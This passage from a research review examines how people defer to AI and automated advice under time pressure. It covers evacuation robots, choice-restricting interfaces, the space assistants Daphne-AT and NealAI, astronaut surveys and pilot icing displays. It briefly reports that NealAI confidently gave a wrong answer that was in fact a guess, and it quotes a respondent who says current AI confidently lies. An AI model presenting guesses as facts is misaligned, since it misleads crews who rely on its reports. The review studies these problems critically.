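According to CBS News, the researchers suggested that people saw the robot as an authority figure and were more likely to trust it under the stress of a fire. They had not expected this result. In earlier studies with more than 1,000 people, members of the same group had found that most people would follow a guide robot in a simulated emergency, but not after it had made a single mistake.

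Participants may have kept following a robot that had failed because the smoke frightened them. They may also have assumed that a university would not let its robot lead them into danger, which would make following it a reasonable judgment about the experiment. Robinette and colleagues counted who followed the robot, but we can't tell from that count which explanation is right.

Later experiments have repeated parts of the design. In *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), a robot led each participant to a cubicle to read a paper, then directed them to a distant, unfamiliar exit during an evacuation. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that nearly 70 people had taken part in such experiments and describes plans to have the robot change its directions midway or have other people ignore it.

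*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* then replicated one of the physical studies in virtual reality, following a preregistered plan. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot closely matched those in the physical version. However, participants did not first see the robot perform unreliably, so the replication does not test the most surprising part of the 2016 result.

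People don't always follow a machine's advice under simulated threat. In *Red or blue door* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze on a military mission and could take or ignore a drone's advice in each room. So few followed it that the researchers could not carry out their planned analysis.

### How far a laboratory deadline resembles real danger

Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues (2022) explain in *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* why this research rarely gets close to real danger. The fight-or-flight response strongly affects how people decide, but it begins only when they believe they may be in danger. A sham emergency convincing enough to produce that belief could also make people panic and hurt themselves. Results from virtual and physical evacuations later matched, which shows that virtual reality can substitute for a drill, but nobody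 has comparable results from real fires to check the drills against.

A failing scrubber also puts a different kind of time pressure on people than a countdown does. The commander would probably have minutes or hours, not seconds, and she might not know exactly how many. Much of the pressure would come from other tasks, such as sorting through the many alarms in Parisi and colleagues' Mars scenario. The pathologists' real workload resembles this more than their ten-second countdown did. Astronauts also train for emergencies, whereas most participants in these studies were doing an unfamiliar task for a small payment. (A Belgian study of time pressure did involve the military, and belongs with the discussion of restricted choices.)

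Despite these differences, the experiments support some predictions for the cabin. The commander is most likely to defer when the diagnosis is already on the screen, she is unsure of her own view, and testing the fan would take longer than she has. High stakes should make her more careful, provided she can check the diagnosis quickly and independently. The effect of fear is much less certain. The best evidence that it increases deference comes from 26 people in artificial smoke, and participants in the earlier simulations reacted to a robot's mistake in the opposite way.

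An agency could learn much about its own risk without frightening anyone. For each serious fault, it could compare how long a trained crew member takes to test the assistant's diagnosis with how long the crew could safely wait. If the test takes nine minutes and the air stays safe for only six, the commander's approval can't serve as a check on that diagnosis, however carefully she reads the screen. The agency would then need a faster test, a larger reserve of air or an assistant that adapts its help to the deadline.

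## How restricted choices affect felt autonomy and responsibility

An assistant can help a commander who is short of time by giving her fewer options. Suppose there are six possible responses to the rising carbon dioxide, and the assistant grays out five of them. It has determined what she will do without persuading her of anything, since she may still believe that a duct is blocked. If she checks the evidence and finds that the assistant is wrong, she can't overrule it as she could a recommendation.

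### Why designers restrict choices

Restriction appeals to designers because people are often poor at telling good advice from bad. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) point out in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* that aircraft already have systems that stop pilots from taking certain actions. In their experiment, 2,751 people labeled photographs with the help of an AI that listed the likely labels. People who could choose only from the list were more accurate than those who could also choose other labels, which suggests that going outside the list was usually a mistake.

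The designers of such a system test the AI on past cases with known answers and set a cutoff so that the list includes the right answer in a chosen percentage of cases, say 95%. In the other 5%, someone who must choose from the list will be wrong. Raising the percentage makes the lists longer, which makes the person's task harder.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests restricted choices in a series of linked decisions. Its 1,600 participants played a game in which a fire spread across 100 tiles of forest and they could put out one burning tile at a time. An AI scored the burning tiles, and players could select only those with scores close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be. At the best setting, which was strict but still left some choice, about 30% fewer tiles burned than when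 people played without restrictions. Players also did 2.3% better than the AI did alone.

A filter that narrows people's options can improve average results and still harm some people. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines counterfactual harm as a case where someone would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Suppose a filter removes the true cause from a commander's options in 5 of 100 faults, and she would have identified three of those five causes without it. The filter does harm in those three cases, even if it helps her in twenty others.

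An agency could estimate this number before installing the filter, using only decisions that crews made without it. The estimate assumes that shortening a list never makes someone's choice worse as long as the right answer stays on it. Nobody can check this for a single decision, because the same person can't make it fresh with both the full list and the shortened one. Experiments can check a weaker assumption about average success, but it gives only a lower and an upper limit on the harm. Using human predictions from two studies, Straitouri and colleagues found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

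### The need for autonomy

These experiments measured performance, not how the restriction felt. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives a reason to consider that feeling. It holds that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (having choices and being the source of one's own actions), competence (handling suitable challenges well) and relatedness (belonging with other people). Goemaere and colleagues used the same theory in their simulated Mars mission.

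Work psychologists link autonomy to performance through motivation, which affects how much effort people make and how long they keep it up. They argue that people who have a say in how they do their job feel more autonomous and find the work more meaningful, which over time makes them more motivated and satisfied. An assistant that gives workers less say could therefore improve each decision and still make them worse at their jobs after a year. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs et al., 2024) cites reviews that support the link between autonomy and motivation. It also describes loan officers whose main task had become entering data and passing on an AI's decision. Some began manipulating the data to regain influence over the result.

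However, work psychologists have also found that too much autonomy can reduce motivation and well-being. A commander with thirty possible repairs and no idea which to try might welcome a shorter list.

### The drone experiment

Faas and colleagues recruited 274 people online to test the effects of restricting choices. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos from a delivery drone, along with its sensor readings. Near the end of each video something went wrong, such as strong wind, a broken propeller or an obstacle ahead. The participant then had seven seconds to choose among six actions, including flying higher and landing immediately. One group could select any of the six. For the other groups, a simulated AI grayed out all but four, two or one.

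In each of the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. Only those rounds counted toward accuracy. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash.

People with one selectable action were significantly more accurate than every other group, and also faster. This is unsurprising because they could press only the correct button. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups with two, four and six actions.

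The partial restrictions left in the incorrect actions that people in an earlier study had chosen most often, so the AI mainly removed ones that few people would have picked. That may explain why the restrictions did not help. The paper's statistical model implies that in the first round about 48% of people with two actions chose correctly, no better than chance, compared with about 33% of people with six. By the ninth round, that gap had nearly closed. Removing tempting mistakes would probably help more, which may be why a partial restriction worked in the wildfire game.

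The group with one action reported less autonomy than every other group. It also found the task less meaningful than the groups with two or six actions did, but was not significantly less motivated. Participants rated their autonomy, the task's meaningfulness and their motivation from 1 to 7 after rounds 1, 5, 9 and 10. The table shows how many points the one-action group scored below the average of the other three groups, calculated from the model's estimates.

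| After round | Felt autonomy | Meaningfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The gap in meaningfulness kept widening over time, but the gap in felt autonomy had opened by the fifth round and then stayed about the same. Faas and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both effects grew stronger over time. Participants spent only about ten minutes working with the system, so the study does not show how a year of single-option screens would affect a crew.

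The one-action group still rated their autonomy at about 4.2 after the ninth round, just above the middle of the scale. This may be because the questionnaire combined two statements, one about how restricted people felt by the available actions and the other "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently". People who had just prevented nine crashes in a row might well agree with the second statement.

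The link between felt autonomy and performance is also only a correlation. Among participants with at least two actions to choose from, each extra point of felt autonomy went with about five percentage points more accuracy. But participants learned whether they had saved the drone before they filled in the questionnaire, so success may have made them feel more autonomous. Talent for the task could also raise both. A better test would change how autonomous people feel without changing the task, for example by describing the same two buttons to one group as the AI's selection and to another as their own shortlist.

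Two 2026 papers by Faas, Uth and colleagues report on this experiment again, with the same 274 participants, so they do not independently confirm its results. *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* covers autonomy, meaningfulness and performance again, and *Don't blame me* adds participants' views on responsibility.

### Responsibility for a crash nobody could prevent

After the final crash, participants rated how much they agreed that they were responsible for it. Those with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than people in the other three groups, which did not differ significantly from one another. Restriction also affected how strongly people felt they had caused the crash and how well they thought they understood it.

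Every action in that round would have crashed the drone, whichever group a participant was in. The one-action group's lower responsibility ratings were therefore closer to the truth, rather than a sign that people were shirking responsibility because a machine had limited them. People with several buttons probably blamed themselves because they assumed that another button would have worked.

Faas and colleagues draw on a common philosophical view that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped cause it and understood enough about the situation. Giving people a single button reduces their causal contribution, and may also reduce their understanding if they stop trying to understand a choice they don't have. The experiment measured only whether people *felt* responsible, which can differ from whether they were. A commander could feel no responsibility for a repair she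 could have stopped, or blame herself for one that the software had made unavoidable.

The paper is less clear on whether participants shifted the blame to the AI. According to the abstract, judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change between the groups, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly.

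### Whether a reject button is a real choice

Every participant, including those in the one-action group, could reject all the actions, but they seldom did. The paper reports 44 rejections in 2,800 decisions, although its figures for the four groups add up to 50. Either total is below 2% of decisions. The one-action group made 22 of the rejections, about 3% of its decisions.

These low rates don't show that people had stopped thinking. In the first nine rounds the available action was always right, so someone who fully understood the situation would not have rejected it. In the tenth, rejecting the actions could not have saved the drone. Testing whether people would use the button to stop a mistake would require rounds in which the AI offered only a harmful action and doing nothing was safer.

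Faas and colleagues call rejection in their task a pseudo-choice, because it could not resolve the situation. The commander's "cancel" button can't resolve hers either if she has no other plan. Even if she has one, she needs a way to know when to press the button.

Adding a second option can make users feel more autonomous without giving them a meaningful choice. In the drone task, two buttons were enough to raise felt autonomy, even though the second one always crashed the drone. Designers who want users to feel in control could exploit this by displaying a sensible repair next to an obviously bad one. Faas and colleagues warn against using choices of little practical importance to make people feel autonomous.

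A nominal choice can also mislead people outside the cabin. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* explains that people may trust the use of an AI more if a human is involved, because they assume the human contributes something valuable. Relatives of the crew might be reassured to hear that the commander approves every repair, without knowing that her screen has only one working button.

### The sense of agency

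People can also lose some of their sense of agency, psychologists' term for the feeling of causing an action and its results, even when they still press the button themselves. This differs from felt autonomy, which is how much choice they think they had.

Researchers can ask people about their sense of agency, but the answers may reflect what people think they ought to say. Many researchers therefore also use an indirect measure called intentional binding. People perceive a voluntary action and its result as closer together in time than a similar involuntary movement and its result, so a shorter perceived gap is supposed to indicate a stronger sense of agency.

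Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, had to steer clear of other planes at four levels of automation:

- the participant chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to engage it
- the computer chose the heading, and the participant entered and engaged it
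- the computer chose and entered the heading, and the participant only engaged it
- the computer did everything while the participant watched

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds later to show whether the maneuver had worked, and participants estimated the delay. The more the computer did, the longer the delay seemed to participants and the lower they rated how strongly they had caused the maneuver.

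At the first three levels, the participant's last act was the same button press, but it felt less like their own doing when the computer had done more of the work beforehand. A commander who approves a finished plan is in much the same position as a participant who only engaged the heading. The evidence is thin, however, with thirteen people and nine trials at each level, and automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay.

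The number of options seems to matter too. In *Freedom, choice, and the sense of agency* (Barlas and Obhi, 2013), 23 students pressed a key, with one, three or seven to choose from, and heard a tone a fifth of a second later. Based on calculations from the group averages, the key press and the tone seemed about 12 milliseconds closer together with one key, 30 with three and 67 with seven. Only the difference between one key and seven was statistically significant overall. *Action Choice and Outcome Congruency Independently Affect Intentional Binding* (Barlas and Kopp, 2018) varied the number of actions from one to four and found that choice affected both this perceived shift, called intentional binding, and how much control people reported.

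All seven keys in the earlier experiment produced the same tone, so even a choice that doesn't affect the outcome may strengthen the sense of agency. Binding is therefore a poor test of whether an interface gives the commander a real choice, since a screen with seven differently worded "approve" buttons might also produce it.

There are other reasons to interpret binding cautiously. *The Role of Intentional Strength in Shaping the Sense of Agency* points out that the original binding experiment found a strong effect with only one key, so choosing *when* to act may be enough to produce it. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* (2025) reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, even though learning gives them more control over the results. A fall in binding over a long mission could therefore mean the crew were becoming more skilled.

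### Attack decisions by military cadets and officers

In the drone experiment, the AI took options away. Adriana Salatino and colleagues at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels instead studied people who kept their options and received advice. Faas and colleagues cite the Brussels group's paper, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (*Scientific Reports*, 2025), as evidence that an AI's behavior heavily influences decisions in morally difficult situations. The paper's findings also led the Brussels group to expect that people would feel less responsible when working with an AI.

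*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) tested this expectation again. Thirty-six cadets and officers played drone operators who decided whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. The rest were moral dilemmas, in which attacking could harm civilians or infrastructure but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and worked both with and without an AI's recommendation. After each decision they saw its outcome, then rated how responsible they felt from −100 (not at all) to 100 (fully).

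The ratings averaged 69 with the AI and 75 without it. They were slightly lower under the shorter time limit, at 71 compared with 73. Both differences were statistically significant, but six points is small on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible for their decisions.

The study provides much less evidence about the decisions themselves. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios that justified it, 2% of those that did not and 60% of the dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report this difference between types of scenario, but no effect of the AI or the time limit on decisions. They had predicted that hurried participants would rely too much on the AI, and they interpret the lower responsibility ratings as support for this. But they do not report how often participants followed the AI's recommendations, or whether the recommendations were good.

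The overall attack rate also can't show whether participants followed the AI. If the AI recommended attacking in half of the dilemmas and holding back in the other half, participants could have obeyed it every time without changing their attack rate much. The statistics imply that the analysis of decisions covered only about 28 of the 36 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

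The task limited participants to two choices, attacking or not attacking. *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) notes that most earlier research on AI and moral decisions shares this limitation, relying on dilemmas with no intermediate choices. A real operator might wait for the civilians to leave or ask for another view of the target. An AI that led people to overlook those options would have an important influence on their decisions, but an experiment with only two choices can't detect it.

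Feeling less responsible may change how people behave when their own interests are involved. In an experiment in *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people could involve an AI in deciding how much money to give someone else, and those who did gave significantly less. People who normally cared more about others were more likely to involve the AI, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the difference. However, participants chose whether to use the AI, and a commander who shares the danger with her crew has little reason to use the software to avoid responsibility.

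### When the safest screen leaves nothing to decide

Restricting choices can make a task safer, but an agency may have put a person in charge so that somebody would be responsible for the result. Faas and colleagues call this a dilemma and ask whether it makes sense to require a human overseer when, as in their experiment, accuracy improves only if people have no meaningful choice left. The overseer adds only delay and an occasional mistaken rejection if the one available action is always right, and can't replace it with a better one if it is sometimes wrong.

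The wildfire game shows that people choosing from a restricted set can sometimes do better than the assistant's first choice, but they have to choose very accurately. Suppose a commander can only approve the assistant's first choice of repair, which is right 90% of the time. If she could instead choose between its first two, which include the right repair 97% of the time, she would do better only by picking correctly in more than about 93% of the cases where the right one is shown. She is unlikely to manage this in seven seconds with the same readings as the assistant, but she might if she has felt the air at the outlet, because then she knows something the assistant doesn't.

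A filter is also easier to defend when it removes repairs that would fail than when it removes risks a crew might reasonably accept. In the drone task, every extra button was another way to crash, so removing the extra buttons took away nothing that participants had reason to want. In Anderson's navigation example, however, a longer route and a riskier one may both be acceptable, and the better choice depends on what the crew care about. An assistant that hides the longer route makes that value judgment for them, even if the remaining route is good.

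For some faults, the safest design may be a single action with no time to question it. An agency would then do better to let the software act and record that the engineers made the decision before launch. Asking the commander to press "approve" would not make the crew safer, and if the repair failed, it could make her what Faas and colleagues call a scapegoat.

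## What studies of space crews have found

An assistant can also leave every option open and tell the crew what it has found. Daphne-AT, which researchers at Texas A&M University built to help with faults in a spacecraft's life support, works this way. They tested it with students in a laboratory and with crews living in a simulated spacecraft. Other teams have tried assistants that answer questions, one at a mock Mars base in Utah and one with an astronaut on the ISS. Most of this research measured how well people worked with the assistant and what they thought of it, and very little of it can show whether they would have caught a bad recommendation.

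### From a sensor reading to a repair

Daphne-AT receives live readings, such as cabin oxygen and carbon dioxide levels, and checks whether each is within its normal range. If one isn't, Daphne-AT alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and gives them a procedure for fixing the problem, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

The assistant uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, to diagnose faults and find procedures. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes a graph with several hundred entries and links, which the team took largely from the procedures NASA uses in its simulated missions. The graph connects parts of the life-support system to the faults that can affect them, and those faults to the procedures that resolve them. For example, high carbon dioxide and a stopped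 motor in the commander's cabin might lead to "failed fan", and then to the steps for replacing the fan. The crew do the repair themselves, so they can stop at any step.

The first version of Daphne-AT could not take in crew members' observations. *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of readings that fit both a clogged filter and a faulty sensor. A crew member could settle the question by looking at the filter, but she could not enter what she saw, so she had to combine it with the readings herself. This left the judgment with her, but the screen would keep showing a diagnosis that ignored her observation. The team was developing a version that would prompt her to inspect the filter and then update its diagnosis.

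They also dropped the voice interface for the first campaign in the simulated spacecraft. Speech recognition worked much less well there than in the laboratory, probably because of echoes, and the software had trouble distinguishing words that sound alike, such as "two" and "to".

### Students in a laboratory and crews in a habitat

*Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, describes an experiment with 12 people who had a background in science or engineering and were about 25 years old on average. Each tried to resolve five faults with Daphne-AT and five without it. They worked in a virtual copy of NASA's Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a habitat in Houston where crews of four live in isolation for weeks.

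Participants resolved an average of 4.1 out of five faults with the assistant and 2.7 without it. They also worked faster, and their scores on NASA's standard workload questionnaire fell from 66 to 46. Their ratings of their situational awareness, or grasp of what was going on, did not change significantly overall, although their ratings of their understanding improved.

The higher score doesn't show whether participants used the diagnosis to work out what had failed or simply followed the procedure. The lower workload is also ambiguous, because the assistant could have saved people either a tedious search through manuals or the effort of reasoning.

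The team then tested Daphne-AT in HERA. Selva and colleagues report that in the first mission, each crew member worked alone on six faults, three with the assistant and three without. The four then worked together on six harder faults, divided the same way. In all, eight crews of four, including NASA engineers, pilots and other professionals, spent 45 days each in the habitat. Daphne-AT made no significant difference to how long they took to resolve faults.

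Daniel Selva, who leads the project, told Texas A&M Engineering that training and experience probably explain part of the difference, since the professionals had more time with the assistant and more practice at resolving faults. This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025), which interviewed Selva, describes the results with experienced crews as mixed and lists trust and task complexity among the other influences. The time spent on repairs may also have hidden a benefit from the assistant. If a crew member needs twenty minutes to take a unit apart and the assistant saves her one minute of diagnosis, a study with eight crews could easily miss the saving.

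The time a crew took can't show whether those who were no faster with Daphne-AT ignored it, checked its diagnosis and agreed, or followed it blindly and spent the same time on the repair. But the result is mildly encouraging for decision autonomy, because it suggests that trained crews could still manage without the assistant. A commander who can do that has a reasonable alternative to approving its advice. A 45-day mission is too short to show whether she would still have that alternative after using the assistant for two years.

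Neither study, as the researchers describe it, included seeded errors, so neither can measure over-reliance.

### Less trust among the professionals

More than 70% of the laboratory participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy. *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation* (Josan, 2024) compares their scores on Jian and colleagues' trust questionnaire with those of 16 people from four HERA missions. The average score was 30.7 in the laboratory and 26.0 when the HERA participants worked alone. Each average has a standard error of about three points, so the 4.7-point difference could easily be chance.

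It is also hard to tell how much trust a score of 30 represents. If the score is the sum of all 12 ratings, with the distrust ratings reversed, the highest possible score is 84 and 30 is low. If it is the trust ratings minus the distrust ratings, the highest possible score is 44 and 30 is high. The second reading better fits what the laboratory participants thought of the assistant.

Lower trust among professionals would not be a bad sign in itself. They may have known the habitat well enough to see what the assistant left out, or they may have been reluctant to change how they worked. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

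### Explanations from an assistant that is sometimes wrong

A later laboratory experiment did vary how often the assistant was right. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) divided 30 people into three groups and gave each group an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Everyone diagnosed faults in two sessions, and the assistant explained its recommendations in only one of them.

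Participants performed better and reported more trust, situational awareness and confidence when they received explanations. The assistant's accuracy significantly affected their performance, workload and confidence, but not their trust.

That last result is worrying, because people should trust an assistant less if it is wrong more often. However, the experiment had only 30 people in three groups, so it could have missed a real difference. Each participant also used an assistant with only one level of accuracy, and people may not realize that an assistant is poor if they have never used a better one and don't learn the right answers.

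Wrong advice makes it possible to study over-reliance, but the number of correct diagnoses doesn't measure it. Researchers would need to count how often participants followed the wrong advice.

In a follow-up, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2026) did measure reliance. They compared basic explanations, which described in words how likely each diagnosis was, with advanced ones that gave numbers and detailed reasons. Participants did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those cases. Explanations are most useful to a commander when the diagnosis is uncertain, because if she sees a 55% chance that the fan is at fault and a 40% chance that the duct is, she knows the duct is worth checking. Relying less on an uncertain diagnosis may also be appropriate.

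### Questions to a language model in the Utah desert

Daphne-AT works from a fixed set of faults and procedures, whereas a language model will attempt almost any question, so crews may find it harder to tell which questions it can answer reliably. *Human-AI Interaction in Space* (Hilgers, Vanderdonckt and Vatavu, 2025) tested a voice assistant called Harmony on seven people during a two-week analog mission at the Mars Desert Research Station. Harmony ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old at the time.

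Participants used Harmony once before the mission and three times during it, on days 4, 8 and 12. The researchers gave them situations to ask about, such as a teammate's dislocated shoulder, a fault in the water supply or a craving for pancakes made from dehydrated ingredients. Participants rated the quality of each answer and their confidence in it. After each session, they filled in a questionnaire about their experience.

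Participants rated the experience positively throughout, but their sense of being in control of the interaction declined over the sessions. Hilgers and colleagues attribute this to answers that were too similar and always equally detailed. However, the conditions also got harder, and participants were tired and wearing spacesuits by the last session, so the assistant may not fully explain the decline. The questionnaire's "trust" score, which concerns data safety, rose, but participants' ratings of how trustworthy the content was fell.

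Participants' average confidence in the answers was about 66%, but their confidence did not rise with the quality ratings they gave. The answers about purifying water got the lowest quality rating of all 15 topics, 1.9 out of 5, and the second-highest confidence, 69%. The pancake recipes got the highest quality rating and below-average confidence. Across the 15 topics, people tended to be slightly more confident in the answers they rated worse. With seven participants, this may be due to chance. Some people also had to ask several times before they got a satisfactory answer, which could have affected the two ratings differently. Participants did voice doubts about the water and medical answers, except those who had expertise in the subject.

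Participants asked questions and rated the replies, but they had no decision to make with the advice. The experiment therefore measures how much control and confidence they felt, not their autonomy in making decisions.

### One astronaut and four robots

In July 2025, an astronaut on the ISS commanded four robots in a mock Martian landscape in Germany while typing questions to NealAI, an assistant built around a small language model. Knestel, Mayershofer and colleagues describe in *NealAI* how the assistant sorts each question by topic, fetches information on that topic, such as the robot's current state, and uses it to write an answer.

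The astronaut first asked five prepared questions in his own words, then any others he liked. He rated the assistant 3 out of 6 for its overall knowledge of the mission, and between 3 and 5 for its helpfulness on particular subjects. Because he was the only participant, these ratings are more like one person's opinion than a research finding.

When the astronaut asked which robot could move fastest, NealAI wrongly named Bert, a small four-legged robot. He then asked, "And how fast is that?" NealAI rejected the question as off-topic because its designers had switched off its memory of the conversation to keep its answers accurate. When he asked about Bert's speed, it correctly replied that it didn't have that information. Its first answer had therefore been a guess, and the astronaut needed a second, fully worded follow-up question to expose it.

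A commander who doubts a diagnosis will often want to ask "why?" or "what if it's the duct?" If the assistant can't follow such questions, she has to accept its answer or start again by herself. How much the assistant remembers of the conversation is a design choice that affects her ability to challenge its advice, though designers may think of it only as a matter of accuracy or convenience.

Knestel and colleagues also put 387 questions to NealAI in simulations, and a team member judged 76% of the answers correct. When the software had fetched information on the right topic, 86% were correct, compared with 43% when it had not. Users would easily spot some errors, such as an instruction to press a button that isn't there, but they could use a false statement about which robot is fastest in a plan without noticing the mistake.

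### What astronauts say they want

An assistant that is right 76% of the time is far less accurate than crews say they would accept. Anderson sent her survey to 123 people in NASA's astronaut and analog astronaut offices. Of the 27 who began it, 25 finished, eight had flown in space, and 17 had taken part in analog missions.

Anderson asked respondents about AI's role in life support, routine checks, a faulty scrubber and a hull puncture that was leaking air. None of them preferred an AI that makes decisions fully autonomously. Across these scenarios, the most popular role was "Assistant", which carries out commands under supervision. Nearly everyone wanted humans to be able to override the AI at all times. In one scenario, 92% wanted the system to be at least 99% free of errors, and up to 84% wanted its decisions to be fully explainable.

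Anderson calculates a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, but that figure assumes a random sample. The respondents were volunteers, who may have had stronger views about AI than the colleagues who didn't reply. Still, it is hard to attribute their unanimity on autonomous decisions just to who replied.

The written comments show more disagreement than the percentages do. One respondent complained that current AI confidently tells lies, and pointed out that a crewmate who did so would be dropped from the flight early in training. Another wanted crews to use AI as "a tool, not a crutch". A third respondent would be comfortable with a system that couldn't explain every decision, as long as it could be shown to beat human performance. That person would defer to a system because of its track record, which is close to what Raz argues for, while most of the others wanted to follow the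 reasoning themselves.

To develop trust in the assistant, some respondents wanted to train with it in many scenarios and see how it reaches decisions. One proposed freezing the software before launch so that the version on board would stay identical to the one on the ground. This would also keep the crew's training relevant, because what a commander learns about where an assistant fails may no longer be true after an update. Another respondent wanted the assistant to learn each person's expertise and point out their blind spots before they decided.

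A respondent who had worked on old ships' systems worried that engineers would lose their knowledge if AI took over. Another argued that the acceptable risk depends on whether a person could step in before the AI's mistake did harm. An agency could likewise compare the time a check takes with the time a crew can wait.

Anderson's survey is good evidence of what crews would want from a design but weak evidence of how they would use it, because people may act differently in an emergency such as a hull leak. A crew member might insist on an override button and never press it. The participants who followed a robot through artificial smoke had just seen it perform badly, and they probably would not have said beforehand that they wanted to follow such a robot. One of Anderson's respondents admitted to answering more as an experienced engineer than as a crew member, and another expected their answers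 to change with time and experience.

Their wishes for a reliable assistant and for the ability to override it may also conflict, because people are bad at noticing the rare failures of a reliable machine. If an assistant is right 99% of the time and a three-year mission has about five urgent faults, as Vera's ISS figures suggest, about 95% of crews would never see it get one of those faults wrong. The other 5% would have to override an assistant that might never have failed them before.

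### When four people get the same advice

Anderson surveyed people one at a time, and most experiments on advice also test people alone. In the cabin, a crew of four would share the diagnosis, and each member's reaction to it would affect the others.

Suppose the flight engineer has felt air moving at the outlet and begun to doubt that the fan has failed. If he says so before anyone looks at the assistant's screen, the crew will start by asking whether it has. If the commander first reads out "failed fan" and sends someone for the spare, the engineer will have to interrupt a repair. If the assistant has also confirmed what the commander already thought, the engineer will have to contradict both of them. But if the assistant lists a blocked duct as a possibility, it supports his doubt, and he may be more willing to speak.

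Four people should be better than one at catching an error. If each has a 30% chance of noticing that a diagnosis is wrong, and they check independently, the chance that at least one will notice is 76%. If only half of those who notice speak up, the chance that anyone raises the error is 48%. If all four look at the same display and reason in the same way, the chance that anyone notices falls back to close to 30%. The benefit of a larger crew depends on people checking different things and on doubters speaking up.

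The pressure to stay silent might come mainly from the other people. In Venerina and colleagues' moral-dilemma experiment, participants often hid their disagreement from a human group but rarely from an AI. By analogy, the engineer might find it easy to disagree with the software but much harder to disagree with three crewmates who have accepted its diagnosis.

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how groups and individuals used an AI's advice to assess whether defendants would commit another crime. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether its advice was right or wrong. They seemed more ready to accept advice, and there was no sign that discussion made people better at spotting errors. However, when groups overturned a wrong recommendation, they were more confident in that decision than individuals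 were.

The HERA trust scores differed in the same direction. The 16 crew members averaged 26.0 when they worked alone and 30.6 when they worked as crews. Working together may have raised their trust. But in the first mission, at least, the group sessions came second and had harder faults, so people had grown more familiar with Daphne-AT by then and may have needed it more. The difference could also be due to chance.

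We can only infer how any of this applies to a crew on the way to Mars. People assessing defendants in an experiment don't have a commander, and they haven't spent a year learning whose hunches to take seriously. A crew who know one another that well might draw out a quiet engineer's doubts, or might have learned to ignore him. Because they share the danger, they have a strong reason to speak up, but they also have a reason to avoid an argument while the gas is rising.

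Researchers could study this in a habitat like HERA by giving each crew one wrong diagnosis late in the mission. In some missions only the commander would see it at first, and in others the whole crew would see it at the same time. Eight crews would be too few to settle which arrangement is safer, but recordings of their conversations would show whether anyone doubted the diagnosis aloud and what the others did next.

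## How pilots, clinicians and military personnel respond to automated advice

In experiments going back more than twenty years, researchers have deliberately given pilots, radiologists and physicians wrong automated advice. As far as the published accounts show, nobody did this to the habitat crews who worked with Daphne-AT. Most of the people in the experiments were doing a version of their own job, so their results bear on whether people who know a job well can tell when a machine is wrong about it, which studies of online workers leave open.

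### Pilots flying into ice

Ice on an aircraft's wings or tail can cause a stall, in which the iced surface abruptly loses lift and the pilot may lose control. The two kinds of stall need nearly opposite responses, and using the wrong one makes the stall worse. If the wings have stalled, the pilot lowers the nose and adds power; if the tail has stalled, the pilot generally pulls the nose up and retracts the flaps. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots often can't see the tail from the cockpit, and at night they may not see much ice anywhere.

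In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared two software displays for helping pilots respond to ice on the aircraft. The status display showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, while the command display gave the pilot instructions. Nine commercial pilots used the status display, nine used the command display and nine used neither. Each pilot made 20 landing approaches in a motion simulator that reproduced the shaking ice can cause. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tail and four had no ice. The software was right 70% of the time.

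Accurate information from either display helped pilots, but inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots who had no display. In one set of results from Bragg and colleagues, pilots stalled 30% of the time without the software, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information.

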